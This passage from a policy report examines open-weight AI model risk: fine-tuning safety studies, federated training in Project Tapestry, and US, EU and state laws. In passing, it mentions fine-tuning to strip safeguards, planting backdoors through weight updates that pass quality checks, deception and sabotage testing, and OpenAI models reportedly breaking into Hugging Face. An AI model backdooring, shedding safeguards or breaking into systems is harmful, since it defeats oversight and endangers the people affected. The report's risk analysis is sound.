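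In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated attacks on a network. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk but would not substantially advance what AI could do. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the fine-tuned copies stayed below the High level.

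The comparison was uneven, as Wallace and colleagues admit. They didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But their training data were limited and their software tools simple, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. In biology, o3 was also no longer the most worrying closed model, because in July OpenAI had started treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single clear jump.

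Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for measuring risk against a baseline that keeps changing, by its own rules and without outside oversight. The last point is slightly unfair, since SecureBio ran tests and other outside groups gave feedback. But OpenAI alone set the threshold and made the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable studies.

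### A similar study in 2026

The closest equivalent in 2026 comes from the American company Thinking Machines, which released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study. One of the outside organisations, FAR.AI, tested whether Inkling would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and another, Apollo Research, tested it for deception and sabotage. None of the four found abilities that would meaningfully increase the risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company also fine-tuned copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and these gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks.

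The conclusion is plausible because Inkling was not the strongest open-weight model. In Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), it scores 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while GLM-5.2 scores 82.7%. But the study was a weaker test of the worst case than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines trained its copies to comply, while OpenAI also trained its copies to become more skilled. Thinking Machines' post also describes the fine-tuning results only in words, while OpenAI published scores.

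The two companies reached almost the same conclusion eleven months apart, but they used very different baselines. Inkling's baseline included GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found would help develop exploits. A finding that a new model was "no worse than what is already available" was therefore much less reassuring in 2026 than in 2025. Thinking Machines agrees that such a finding is "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

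GLM-5.3 is a harder case because it did advance what open-weight models could do in cyberattacks. Zhipu let vetted security partners test it first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Zhipu, recommend the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well behind. Under that rule, a model a few months behind the best closed models could escape the strictest tests even if it were the most dangerous model anyone could download.

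### The American government's 2024 conclusion

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the president on whether to restrict open-weight models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments and concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, track how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and be ready to act.

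NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already published. This standard is demanding because a danger that open and closed models share equally does not count. NTIA added that releasing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

Some of NTIA's premises from 2024 no longer hold. It was unsure whether open models would add much to cyber risk, expected the largest near-term effect to come from phishing and similar tricks, and thought hackers might not bother to change their methods. Open-weight models can now develop exploits and, at least occasionally, complete a simulated attack on a whole network. NTIA also expected open models to match closed ones within "months or years", and the gap is now a matter of months.

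The premise about weapons is now weaker, though it hasn't clearly failed. NTIA stated that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. A year later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High, which shows that it was no longer confident this was true of closed models. The gpt-oss and Inkling studies don't settle the question for open models, because both mainly compared them with other AI models. A group of non-experts with only a search engine would have been a better comparison.

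Cyber risk now probably meets NTIA's conditions. GLM-5.3 can do more than earlier open-weight models and older hacking tools, and it lacks the filters that stop many requests to closed models. That doesn't automatically justify restrictions, since NTIA also wanted to weigh the benefits, and the gain to defenders has not yet been measured.

NTIA was right to worry that evidence would arrive too late. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Zhipu published the weights. The Trump administration has since set up a voluntary safety review for new models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

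## Training a shared model across countries

OpenAI chose what to train gpt-oss on and then judged whether it was safe to publish, and Thinking Machines did the same with Inkling. The people who downloaded the models had no part in these decisions. Yann LeCun makes the same complaint about open-weight models in general in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

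The Alliance launched Project Tapestry on 8 April 2026 to change this. Institutions in many countries would train one model together while each kept control of its own data. Each could then adapt the model into a version it owned. BLOOM's volunteers also built a model together, but they trained it on a single French supercomputer. Tapestry would spread the training across institutions with different employers, laws and hardware.

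### Why downloadable weights are not enough

About 30 researchers and institutional partners met in Paris in May to plan the project. In its report on the workshop, the AI Alliance (2026) argues that a country that wants control over its AI has two poor options. It can rely on a foreign developer's model, which it cannot fully inspect or govern, or it can train its own, which will probably be weaker. People tend to use the better model, so a weak national one gives a country little control over the AI its citizens use. The Alliance proposes to pool enough data, computing power and staff to compete with the best.

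It expects the data to be the main advantage. The AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*, an account of a June event in New York, cites an estimate that developers could use up all public human-written text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Much other material, such as industrial records, scientific databases and national archives, is not on the open web. Web text is also skewed towards English. Kaushik Bhatta of the Alliance told the event that about 5% of people speak English as a first language but half of web text is in English. Pedro Ortiz Suarez of Common Crawl put the English share nearer 40%.

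The argument about control is stronger than the one about performance. Members with a real say over the training data would have a kind of control that downloading a model can't give them. But nobody has shown that unusual data would make a shared model better than those of the leading laboratories, which can also buy private data or generate more. The K2-Horizon team generated about two thirds of its pre-training tokens synthetically, so a shortage of public text is not a hard limit.

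### One round of training

Phones have used federated learning for years. A phone keyboard, for instance, can receive a model that predicts the next word, train it on what the owner types, and send back only the changes to the model. *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) uses phones to introduce Tapestry's version, which has tens of large sites instead of millions of small devices. Dean Wampler, who works at IBM and co-leads the project's architecture, calls Tapestry's layout "N+1", for N sites and one central node.

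Project Tapestry (2026) describes a cycle that works roughly like this:

1. The central node sends every site the current weights of the shared model.
2. Each site trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps. In one step, the model reads a batch of text and the training program adjusts the weights slightly.
3. The site subtracts the weights it received from the weights it now has. It sends back only this difference, called a weight delta.
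4. The central node checks the deltas, rejects any that fail, averages the rest and adds the average to the shared model.
5. The central node sends out the new version, and the next round begins.

The simplest way to combine the deltas is a weighted average:

w′ = w + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here w is one of the model's weights before the merge, and w′ is the same weight afterwards. Δ₁ is the first site's change to that weight, and n₁ is how much that change counts, which usually depends on how much data the site used.

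Suppose site A trains on three million documents and site B on one million, and that a certain weight starts at 0.50. Training at A raises it by 0.08, and training at B lowers it by 0.04. A counts for three quarters and B for one quarter, so the change is

0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × (−0.04) = 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05

and the weight becomes 0.55. If the sites counted equally, it would become 0.52. The central node does the same for every other weight, so the choice of n settles how far each member shapes the model.

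Tapestry builds on DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. DiLoCo averages the changes that separate groups of processors make to the model, then updates the shared model in that direction, with some momentum from earlier rounds. In tests on small language models, eight groups matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

That saving is what makes training between countries practical. Inside a data centre, processors exchange updates at every step or every few steps over links that carry terabytes per second. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 14 gigabytes. For a run of 10,000 steps, the amount one site would have to send depends on how often it merges:

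| Merge | Transfers | Data sent by one site | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10,000 | 140 terabytes | 13 days |
| Every 250 steps | 40 | 560 gigabytes | 75 minutes |
| Every 500 steps | 20 | 280 gigabytes | 37 minutes |

Each site must also download the new shared model every round, which doubles the traffic. Sites can reduce this traffic by compressing their updates.

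Some data may still leave its owner. Workshop participants discussed four kinds of contribution: openly shared data, data that the consortium may train on but not pass on, data that stays on local computers while only weight updates leave, and data that a member uses only in its own version of the model. The project promises on its website that "raw corpora are never shipped", but it also lets members contribute data privately to a central training collection, so the promise seems to cover only the last two kinds.

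### Milestone Zero

The Alliance completed the project's first technical test, Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. The test consisted of two experiments at four sites: BharatGen (a government-backed Indian model developer), Monash University in Australia, and locations in Sydney and Virginia. The sites exchanged only weights, not training data. BharatGen and Monash worked as a pair, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026), so the other two sites presumably formed the second pair.

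When the teams halved the number of merges but kept the total amount of training the same, the result was about a third worse. The AI Alliance's summary omits the size of the models and the measure used, so the figure is hard to compare with other experiments. It makes sense that fewer merges would give a worse result, though, because each copy of the model drifts towards its own site's data between merges, and the further the copies drift apart, the less useful their average becomes.

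Merging more often requires little extra data transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model, since going from 20 merges to 40 adds only 280 gigabytes. A frontier model as large as Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a single transfer would take about twelve and a half hours, and forty would take three weeks. National laboratories have faster connections, but a small university joining from a poorer country may not.

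In the experiment between India and Australia, the Indian site had more processors and network capacity, so it finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of updates from Monash, the Australian site. Its model therefore had little chance to learn from the Australian data. The teams had set a limit on how long any site would wait for another, which kept the faster site's processors from standing idle and let local training continue when a connection dropped.

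This is an awkward result for a project meant to give more countries a say. A member with slow hardware might have a full vote on the project's board and still contribute very little to the model. Giving slower sites less work per round would help them keep up, but the model would then be trained on less of their data.

The teams also trained a model further on text from particular cultures. This changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. Such a model might agree in a survey that family duties come before personal ambition, then give a student the same career advice as before. The project had anticipated this difficulty. In its description of Project Tapestry's *Sovereign Alignment Work Group*, it asks what evidence would show a change in behaviour beyond "surface style".

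The Alliance deserves credit for publishing this failure on the project's main page. It was less careful in its press release of 1 October, where it announced that teams had "demonstrated cultural alignment" for India and Vietnam but left out the finding about behaviour.

### Partners, money and the next steps

Besides BharatGen and Monash, the consortium includes Stony Brook University, Flower Labs, which makes federated learning software, and Aitomatic, the company of Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect. Common Crawl joined for the next stage, along with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, and the GSMA, the trade body for mobile phone operators. Vietnam's leaders have said they intend to work with the project on a national model, a weaker commitment than BharatGen's.

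Milestone One was to run from September to November. Its aims were to expand from two sites to many, to close the gap between survey answers and behaviour, and to turn a first draft of data rules into a framework that partners can sign. The AI Alliance had not announced any results on its blog by 5 November.

The project then plans to train a small model from scratch and produce the first members' versions by the end of 2026. Early use by governments and industry would follow in the first half of 2027. A frontier-scale run would follow in summer 2027 or later, if the project has enough computing power, data and money. At the start of the plan, in May 2026, the only training code in the project's public repository was a small demonstration, according to Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Repo Guide*.

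Money may be a bigger obstacle than software. Project Tapestry puts the entry cost of centralised frontier training at more than 200 million dollars. If the Alliance met its 2026 targets, it would have more than that, with 100 million dollars in funding and donated computing worth about 175 million at 2 dollars an hour for each processor. But this is supposed to cover all its open projects, not only Tapestry.

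### A larger run over the internet

Others have already trained much bigger models across scattered sites. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* reports progress on Covenant72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that began training over the open internet in September 2025. More than 20 participants supplied the computing power. Anyone could join without approval, although they needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors to be competitive. The developers planned to train the model on 1.2 trillion tokens. Exchanging updates added only 6% overhead.

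The developers compared the first checkpoint of Covenant72B, taken early in the run, with early checkpoints of K2, a centrally trained model of similar size from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Covenant72B did better on ARC-E and ARC-C, two sets of school science questions, and slightly worse on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The comparison is approximate because participants sent only their updates, so the developers had to estimate how many tokens the model had seen.

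The result is good evidence that a fairly large model can be trained over slow connections, but much weaker evidence that a frontier model can be. Kimi K3 has almost 40 times as many parameters, and the largest K2-Horizon model was pre-trained on more than 12 times as many tokens.

Covenant72B also avoided Tapestry's hardest problem, which is that averaging is more likely to go wrong when updates conflict. Its participants all trained on the same public dataset, so their updates pulled the model in roughly the same direction. Tapestry's members would train on different languages and subjects, so their updates are more likely to conflict. When the AI Alliance launched the project, its *Project Tapestry* (2026) stated that "the science is ready" and that only coordination remained. That was premature, as Milestone Zero has since turned up open technical questions about merging and uneven hardware.

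### Protection against capture

Nguyen told the Paris workshop that the project's governing principle is "anti-capture". Partners who take part should not "then have things yanked" because someone else changed their business plan. He wants the architecture to guarantee this, so members do not have to rely on contracts or goodwill.

The design does offer that protection, because every site holds a full copy of the shared model and can keep training it alone. If a government ordered the central node to shut down, as the American government in effect did with Fable 5, the members would lose future versions but keep the one they had.

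A member could also capture the project by dominating the merges. In Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, the small demonstration in the repository, the coordinator rejects deltas below a minimum quality and caps each participant's share of the merge. In the earlier example, a 60% cap would lower A's share from 0.75 to 0.6 and the resulting weight from 0.55 to about 0.53.

A cap has limits, since a company that joined through three subsidiaries would have three caps, and so would a government with three laboratories. The cap may also hold back the member with the best data. Project Tapestry's *Base Model Training Work Group* still lists as open questions how to weight contributions without inviting capture and who decides how often sites merge. The demonstration's developers do not claim to have built production-ready governance.

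At the workshop, Wampler proposed further safeguards borrowed from open-source software. The project would keep a history of every version, and trusted maintainers would review each delta before merging it and could later roll back a single delta. But a delta is as unreadable as the weights, so reviewers can only add it to the model and test the result.

Rolling back a delta completely is also hard. Suppose reviewers find a fault in A's contribution five rounds after the merge that took the weight from 0.50 to 0.55. They can subtract the 0.06 that came from A, but every site has since trained from a model that contained A's change, so their later deltas partly depend on it. To remove the fault completely, the project would have to go back to the version before the merge and repeat the five rounds without A. It would have to do the same if a country left and wanted the influence of its data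 removed. At the workshop, Hector Liu of the K2 team argued that developers must be able to trace a model's checkpoints and behaviour back to its training data for this reason. Such tracing would at least show how far back to go.

These safeguards mostly restrain the sites, but the centre also has a good deal of power. The AI Alliance describes a base model "developed centrally", and its website lists "centralized technical integration" as a principle. Whoever runs the central node can decide which deltas to accept and how much weight to give each one. Early versions may also start from another developer's model, because the training group plans to adopt an existing open-weight model first and replace it later. The members would then inherit that developer's choices about data, which Tapestry set out to avoid.

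At the launch, the AI Alliance promised a board of representatives from "major contributing organizations" but did not define "major". If seats go to those who supply the most processors or money, the board will reproduce the imbalance between the Indian and Australian sites. People whom the model affects but who contribute nothing would have no representative unless a member chose to speak for them. The roadmap lists initial governance and a legal entity among the tasks for the stage that began in September.

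### What weight updates can reveal or carry

The Alliance said at the launch that the system would keep data at home "by design, not by agreement". Even if the files stay at home, the model updates shared in federated learning can reveal some of the information in them. Researchers have used such updates to reconstruct training data, to tell whether a particular record was in it, and to infer general properties of a dataset. *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, from the American standards agency NIST, therefore treats the updates as something to protect.

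Project Tapestry argues that its deltas are less risky than updates sent after every step, because each delta combines hundreds or thousands of steps and so dilutes the trace of any one example. This is probably right about attempts to reconstruct data directly from an update. It also means that merging more often, which Milestone Zero favoured, would weaken the protection somewhat.

However, the central node could get at a site's data more simply. It already has the shared model, so adding the site's delta gives it the complete locally trained model, which it can query. Language models memorise some of their training text, especially passages that appear many times. A site that trained on court files or patients' letters could therefore reveal some of their contents without sending the documents themselves. At the New York event, Wampler called the memorisation of private data a critical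 problem.

Sites can hide their individual deltas with a method called secure aggregation. In the two-site example, A's weighted contribution was 0.06 and B's was −0.01. The two sites could agree on a secret number, say 7, which A adds and B subtracts:

A sends 7.06, B sends −7.01, and the total is still 0.05.

The central node gets the average but cannot see what either site contributed, so it cannot review, reject or roll back A's delta. Project Tapestry's *Work Groups* lists secure aggregation among the security group's tasks, but the project's architects want to review every contribution. The project could run the review inside protected hardware that hides the deltas from the operator, which is also on the group's list, but the members would then have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

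Differential privacy avoids this particular conflict. It limits how much one example can change the weights and adds random noise, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Privacy and Security Controls*, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, recommends using differential privacy where needed, testing for leaks and documenting the remaining risk. The Tapestry demonstration comes with no claim of formal privacy protection, which is reasonable for a demonstration but would be a serious gap in a run with hospital data.

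Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined suggested keeping sensitive content out of the weights and letting a model query it when someone asks a question. The owner can see who uses the query service and can switch it off. A model may gain less general skill from looking data up than from training on them, but querying looks like the safer choice for private records. OpenMined is building such a system for 70 news organisations in Indonesia.

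A site could send a harmful update by mistake, for example after training on badly scanned text. It could also deliberately plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. A model with a backdoor would still do well on normal tests, so a minimum quality score probably would not catch it. Averaging the sites' updates would weaken the backdoor but might not remove it.

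GovTech suggests monitoring the statistics of each update and considering "robust" averaging methods. One such method takes the median of the proposed changes instead of the mean, so that a single extreme value has little effect. In Tapestry, this method could discard the diversity that the project wants, because an update from a site that trained on Vietnamese legal archives might look extreme next to updates from ten sites that trained mostly on English.

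### Halting a run or refusing release

The Alliance presents it as a strength that Tapestry has "no single authority over the run". That prevents any one company from taking the model away, but someone may need to stop the training if the model turns out to be dangerous. The published descriptions of the project's working groups, which the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site calls provisional, and the demonstration code settle only part of this:

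| Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Who can reject a bad update? | The central coordinator, in the demonstration |
| Who develops the tests and conditions for release? | The evaluation and certification group |
| Who works out members' decision rights? | The governance and participation group |
| Which safety rules bind every member? | An open question for the alignment group |
| Who can refuse release if the model fails a test? | No named body |
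| Who can halt a run? | No named body |

The operator of the central node could halt the shared run by refusing to merge any more deltas, but it could not make the members stop training. Each would still have the latest version, and the system lets local training continue when a connection fails. This protects members from capture, and it also allows a member to keep training after a decision to stop.

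Withholding a model from release would be harder for Tapestry than for OpenAI. A single developer can keep the weights on its own servers while it runs tests, but Tapestry has to send every new version to all its sites to continue the training. If 30 sites each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26%. Any site could also remove the safeguards from its own version of the model, and the members have not yet agreed which safeguards they must all keep.

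The central node could test the shared model for dangerous abilities after each merge, before sending it out again. If the members agreed in advance on a result that would stop the next round, they could stop without an emergency vote, while the most capable version was still in one place. Stopping would not recall earlier versions, and a member could train its own copy past the limit, though only with its own data and processors. The Alliance does not plan a frontier-scale run before summer 2027, so it has some time to write such a rule.

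## How laws treat models that cannot be recalled

A law can bind every developer in a country, while Tapestry's members can bind only themselves, but neither lawmakers nor members can recall copies that people have already downloaded. If a law requires developers to monitor a model, shut it down or answer for whatever users do with it, the developer of an open-weight model can comply only by not publishing it, because those duties require control that the developer loses on release.

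Lawmakers can avoid this by placing duties on the developer before release, when it still has the only copy, or on the companies that run the model afterwards. The AI Alliance has fought two American state bills over where those duties should fall.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations).

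The AI Alliance's statement against the bill addressed an early version, which required developers to be able to halt a model and everything derived from it. The Alliance pointed out that nobody can do this once others have downloaded the weights. The bill offered a "limited duty exemption" for safer models, but a developer had to decide before training whether its model qualified. A model did not qualify if outside experts could bring out a hazardous capability by fine-tuning it. The Alliance objected that fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything" and that few models, if any, would therefore be exempt.

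The objection about timing was sound, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The objection about fine-tuning was exaggerated. O'Brien and colleagues later built models that resisted such fine-tuning, and OpenAI measured how much fine-tuning could add to the capabilities of gpt-oss.

The Alliance asked for a workable exemption, duties limited to what developers control, and specific exceptions for open source. Wiener amended the bill several times before the legislature passed it in August 2024:

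| Subject | Early text | Final text | Objection met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The model and all its derivatives | Only training runs, models and derivatives that the developer controls | Yes |
| Exemption | Available if the developer rules out hazardous capabilities before training | No exemption; all covered models have the same duties | No, though the problem of timing disappeared |
| Later fine-tuning | No point at which a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility | Responsibility passes to anyone who fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million | In part |
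| Open source | No general exception | No general exception, but one seat on a new advisory and rule-making board | No |

The limit on fine-tuning would have protected a developer whose model another large company had rebuilt, but not one whose model had its safeguards removed cheaply. Renting 64 processors for a day at 2 dollars an hour each costs about 3,000 dollars, far below the limit of 10 million dollars. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over such copies, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have ruled out publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model.

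The Alliance was therefore right that the final bill could restrict open release. By then, however, any restriction would have rested on a judgement about danger, because the bill no longer imposed the impossible duty to shut down other people's computers. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere, unless that source was itself a covered model. This was a test of marginal risk with a fairly stable baseline, since a developer could not justify its own release by pointing to another developer's frontier release.

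The AI Alliance issued a second statement before the governor's decision, saying that its concerns from May remained and favouring a veto. It did not mention the change to the shutdown rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles the Alliance's preference for regulating applications.

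Hugging Face, a founding member of the Alliance, was more conciliatory in a separate letter to Wiener. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers and start-ups. They accepted that developers share responsibility for safety, but wanted each party's duties to match what it can do. They asked Wiener to clarify the "reasonable assurance" that developers would have to give, reconsider the tests required for derivatives, and require the proposed Frontier Model Division to update its thresholds regularly. They also wanted a broader definition of open source, because many developers attach some conditions to their models.

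Later that month, lawmakers replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use in negligence cases, and dropped the Frontier Model Division. These changes can't be credited to the letter alone, since Anthropic and others had asked for similar ones. Despite its mild tone, the letter called for changes to the bill's fundamental structure.

Its main comparison was also rather weak. The three organisations wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. But SB 1047 was about models that might give criminals a skill they lack, which a word processor does not do.

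### New York's RAISE Act

In a letter of 10 June 2025, the Alliance's trade association made a stronger prediction about New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, warning that the bill would "likely serve as a de facto ban" on releasing large open source models in the state (AI Alliance, 2025). It argued that developers would have to foresee an indefinite range of uses and pay for harm they could not prevent. It also expected developers to forbid New York companies from using their free models.

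The letter's objection had some merit for the version of the bill then before the legislature. That version barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. But it held the developer responsible for other people's misuse of a model only if the developer was a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable result, and there was a reasonable way to prevent it. The Alliance called these concepts untested. They were untested for AI, but American courts have long applied similar ones to other products.

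When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she agreed with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, California's narrower successor to SB 1047. The rewritten law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

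None of these duties requires a developer to recall a model or control its users. California's law requires large developers to explain how they secure their "unreleased" weights, which implies that they may release others. However, the duty to report incidents fits open-weight models poorly. A company that hosts its own model may notice an attack in its records, but the developer of a downloaded model may learn of one only from the news or not at all.

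The Alliance's criticism of the computing threshold still applies, since New York kept the figure of 10²⁶ operations. Efficient models can become dangerous without reaching it, as the Alliance argued. But the threshold also spares most of the community that the Alliance speaks for. A common estimate of the computing used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens, this gives

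6 × 375 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

or less than 40% of the threshold, before counting post-training. The true figure is lower still if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do.

It is too early to say what the RAISE Act will do, but the prediction of a de facto ban already looks wrong for the law as enacted. California's version has applied since January 2026, according to Tam's review of the state laws, *United States*, and Thinking Machines, a San Francisco company, still published Inkling in July. This is only modest evidence, because Thinking Machines may fall below the revenue threshold. A better test will be whether a company the size of Meta or Amazon publishes a frontier-scale model after January and lets New Yorkers use it.

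The warning about licences that exclude New York was more plausible. In 2024 Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to people and companies based in the European Union. A similar clause excluding New York would be easy to spot. The Alliance may also deserve some credit for the milder law, since it was one of many groups that criticised the earlier text. But its letter is not a fair description of the rules developers now face.

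### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these laws with an explicit exemption for open source models. It gives developers of general-purpose models four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
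- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of open source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The exemption saves less work than it seems to, because a developer that releases a model properly has already written much of the documentation. Developers must still meet the duties on copyright and training data, the subjects on which most open-weight developers disclose least.

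Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a developer loses the exemption if it limits the model to research, charges for access or requires some commercial users to obtain a separate licence. Kimi K3 would therefore probably not qualify, even though anyone can download and misuse it, because large hosting businesses need Moonshot's agreement.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, although the developer can argue otherwise. Training K2-Horizon's largest model might have taken more or less than 10²⁵ operations, depending on how many of its parameters are active at a time. Even if they publish the weights, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, try to provoke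 dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A company that builds an open model into a product may have further duties. If a hospital supplier uses one in a system that helps diagnose patients, the Act's rules for high-risk systems can apply regardless of the model's licence. Someone who fine-tunes a model can also become responsible for the result as a new model. The guidelines generally apply this when fine-tuning uses a third of the original training computation, close to California's 30% for a model just over its threshold. Removing safeguards takes far less computation, so in Europe too the original developer has to consider in advance that someone might do it.

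Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and, if necessary, require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, "recall" can mean little more than removing the files from public sites and stopping European hosts from offering it. Evaluation before release therefore matters far more for these models than the Commission's powers after release.

The Act also assumes that a model has an identifiable provider. For a model built by a consortium, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider. Before offering a model in Europe, Project Tapestry would need to decide who its coordinator is and whether that body could meet the provider's duties on behalf of members it does not control.

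### American federal policy in late 2026

No US federal law specifically governs the release of model weights. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. On 4 August officials described the details to leading AI companies at a closed meeting.

The reports of that meeting agree that open-weight models are exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described the exemption in general terms. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that it includes models from American companies, and the Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that it includes Chinese models too. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cited American press reports that the review covers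 only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, though exempt models might face review later if their capabilities increase sharply.

These accounts come from unnamed people, and Hess reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. No official text confirms the exemption. An exemption as broad as reported would be odd, because the review would skip the models for which testing before release matters most. The government cannot easily make Moonshot or Zhipu submit a model, which may be why it exempted open-weight models. But that doesn't explain exempting American open-weight developers, who could take part as easily as closed ones.

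The government still tests some Chinese models despite the exemption. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September, a month after the reported decision. It can download any model without the developer's consent once the model is published, but by then everyone else can download it too.

Congress is considering stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three main bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety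 standards.

Hashim and colleagues do not include open weights among the differences they describe, and the FRONTIER Act's definitions may explain why. The official summary of the July version, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), defines a frontier model by its training computation, again more than 10²⁶ operations, so an open-weight model would count in the same way as a closed one. The bill text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), counts a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk. Developers above the threshold would have to report on their models and on incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual outside audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the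 forum LessWrong.

The same legal wording would affect open-weight and hosted models differently. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could refuse to approve an open-weight model while the developer still had the only copy. The SAFE AI Act's emergency halting orders would work well against a hosted model, but once a model's weights were published, they could only stop further distribution. The draft's liability rule would also raise a question that SB 1047 raised. If someone fine-tuned a model and it then attacked a company unprompted, a court would have to decide whose model it was.

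The AI Kill Switch Act shows one way to keep a shutdown duty away from open developers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if an operator offers them to others, that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

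A developer that gives its weights away would rarely earn that much from them. A large hosting company might, and it could switch off its own servers. The revenue test roughly matches responsibility to control, unlike SB 1047's early text. The test's weakness is that a free model can be just as dangerous as a profitable one.

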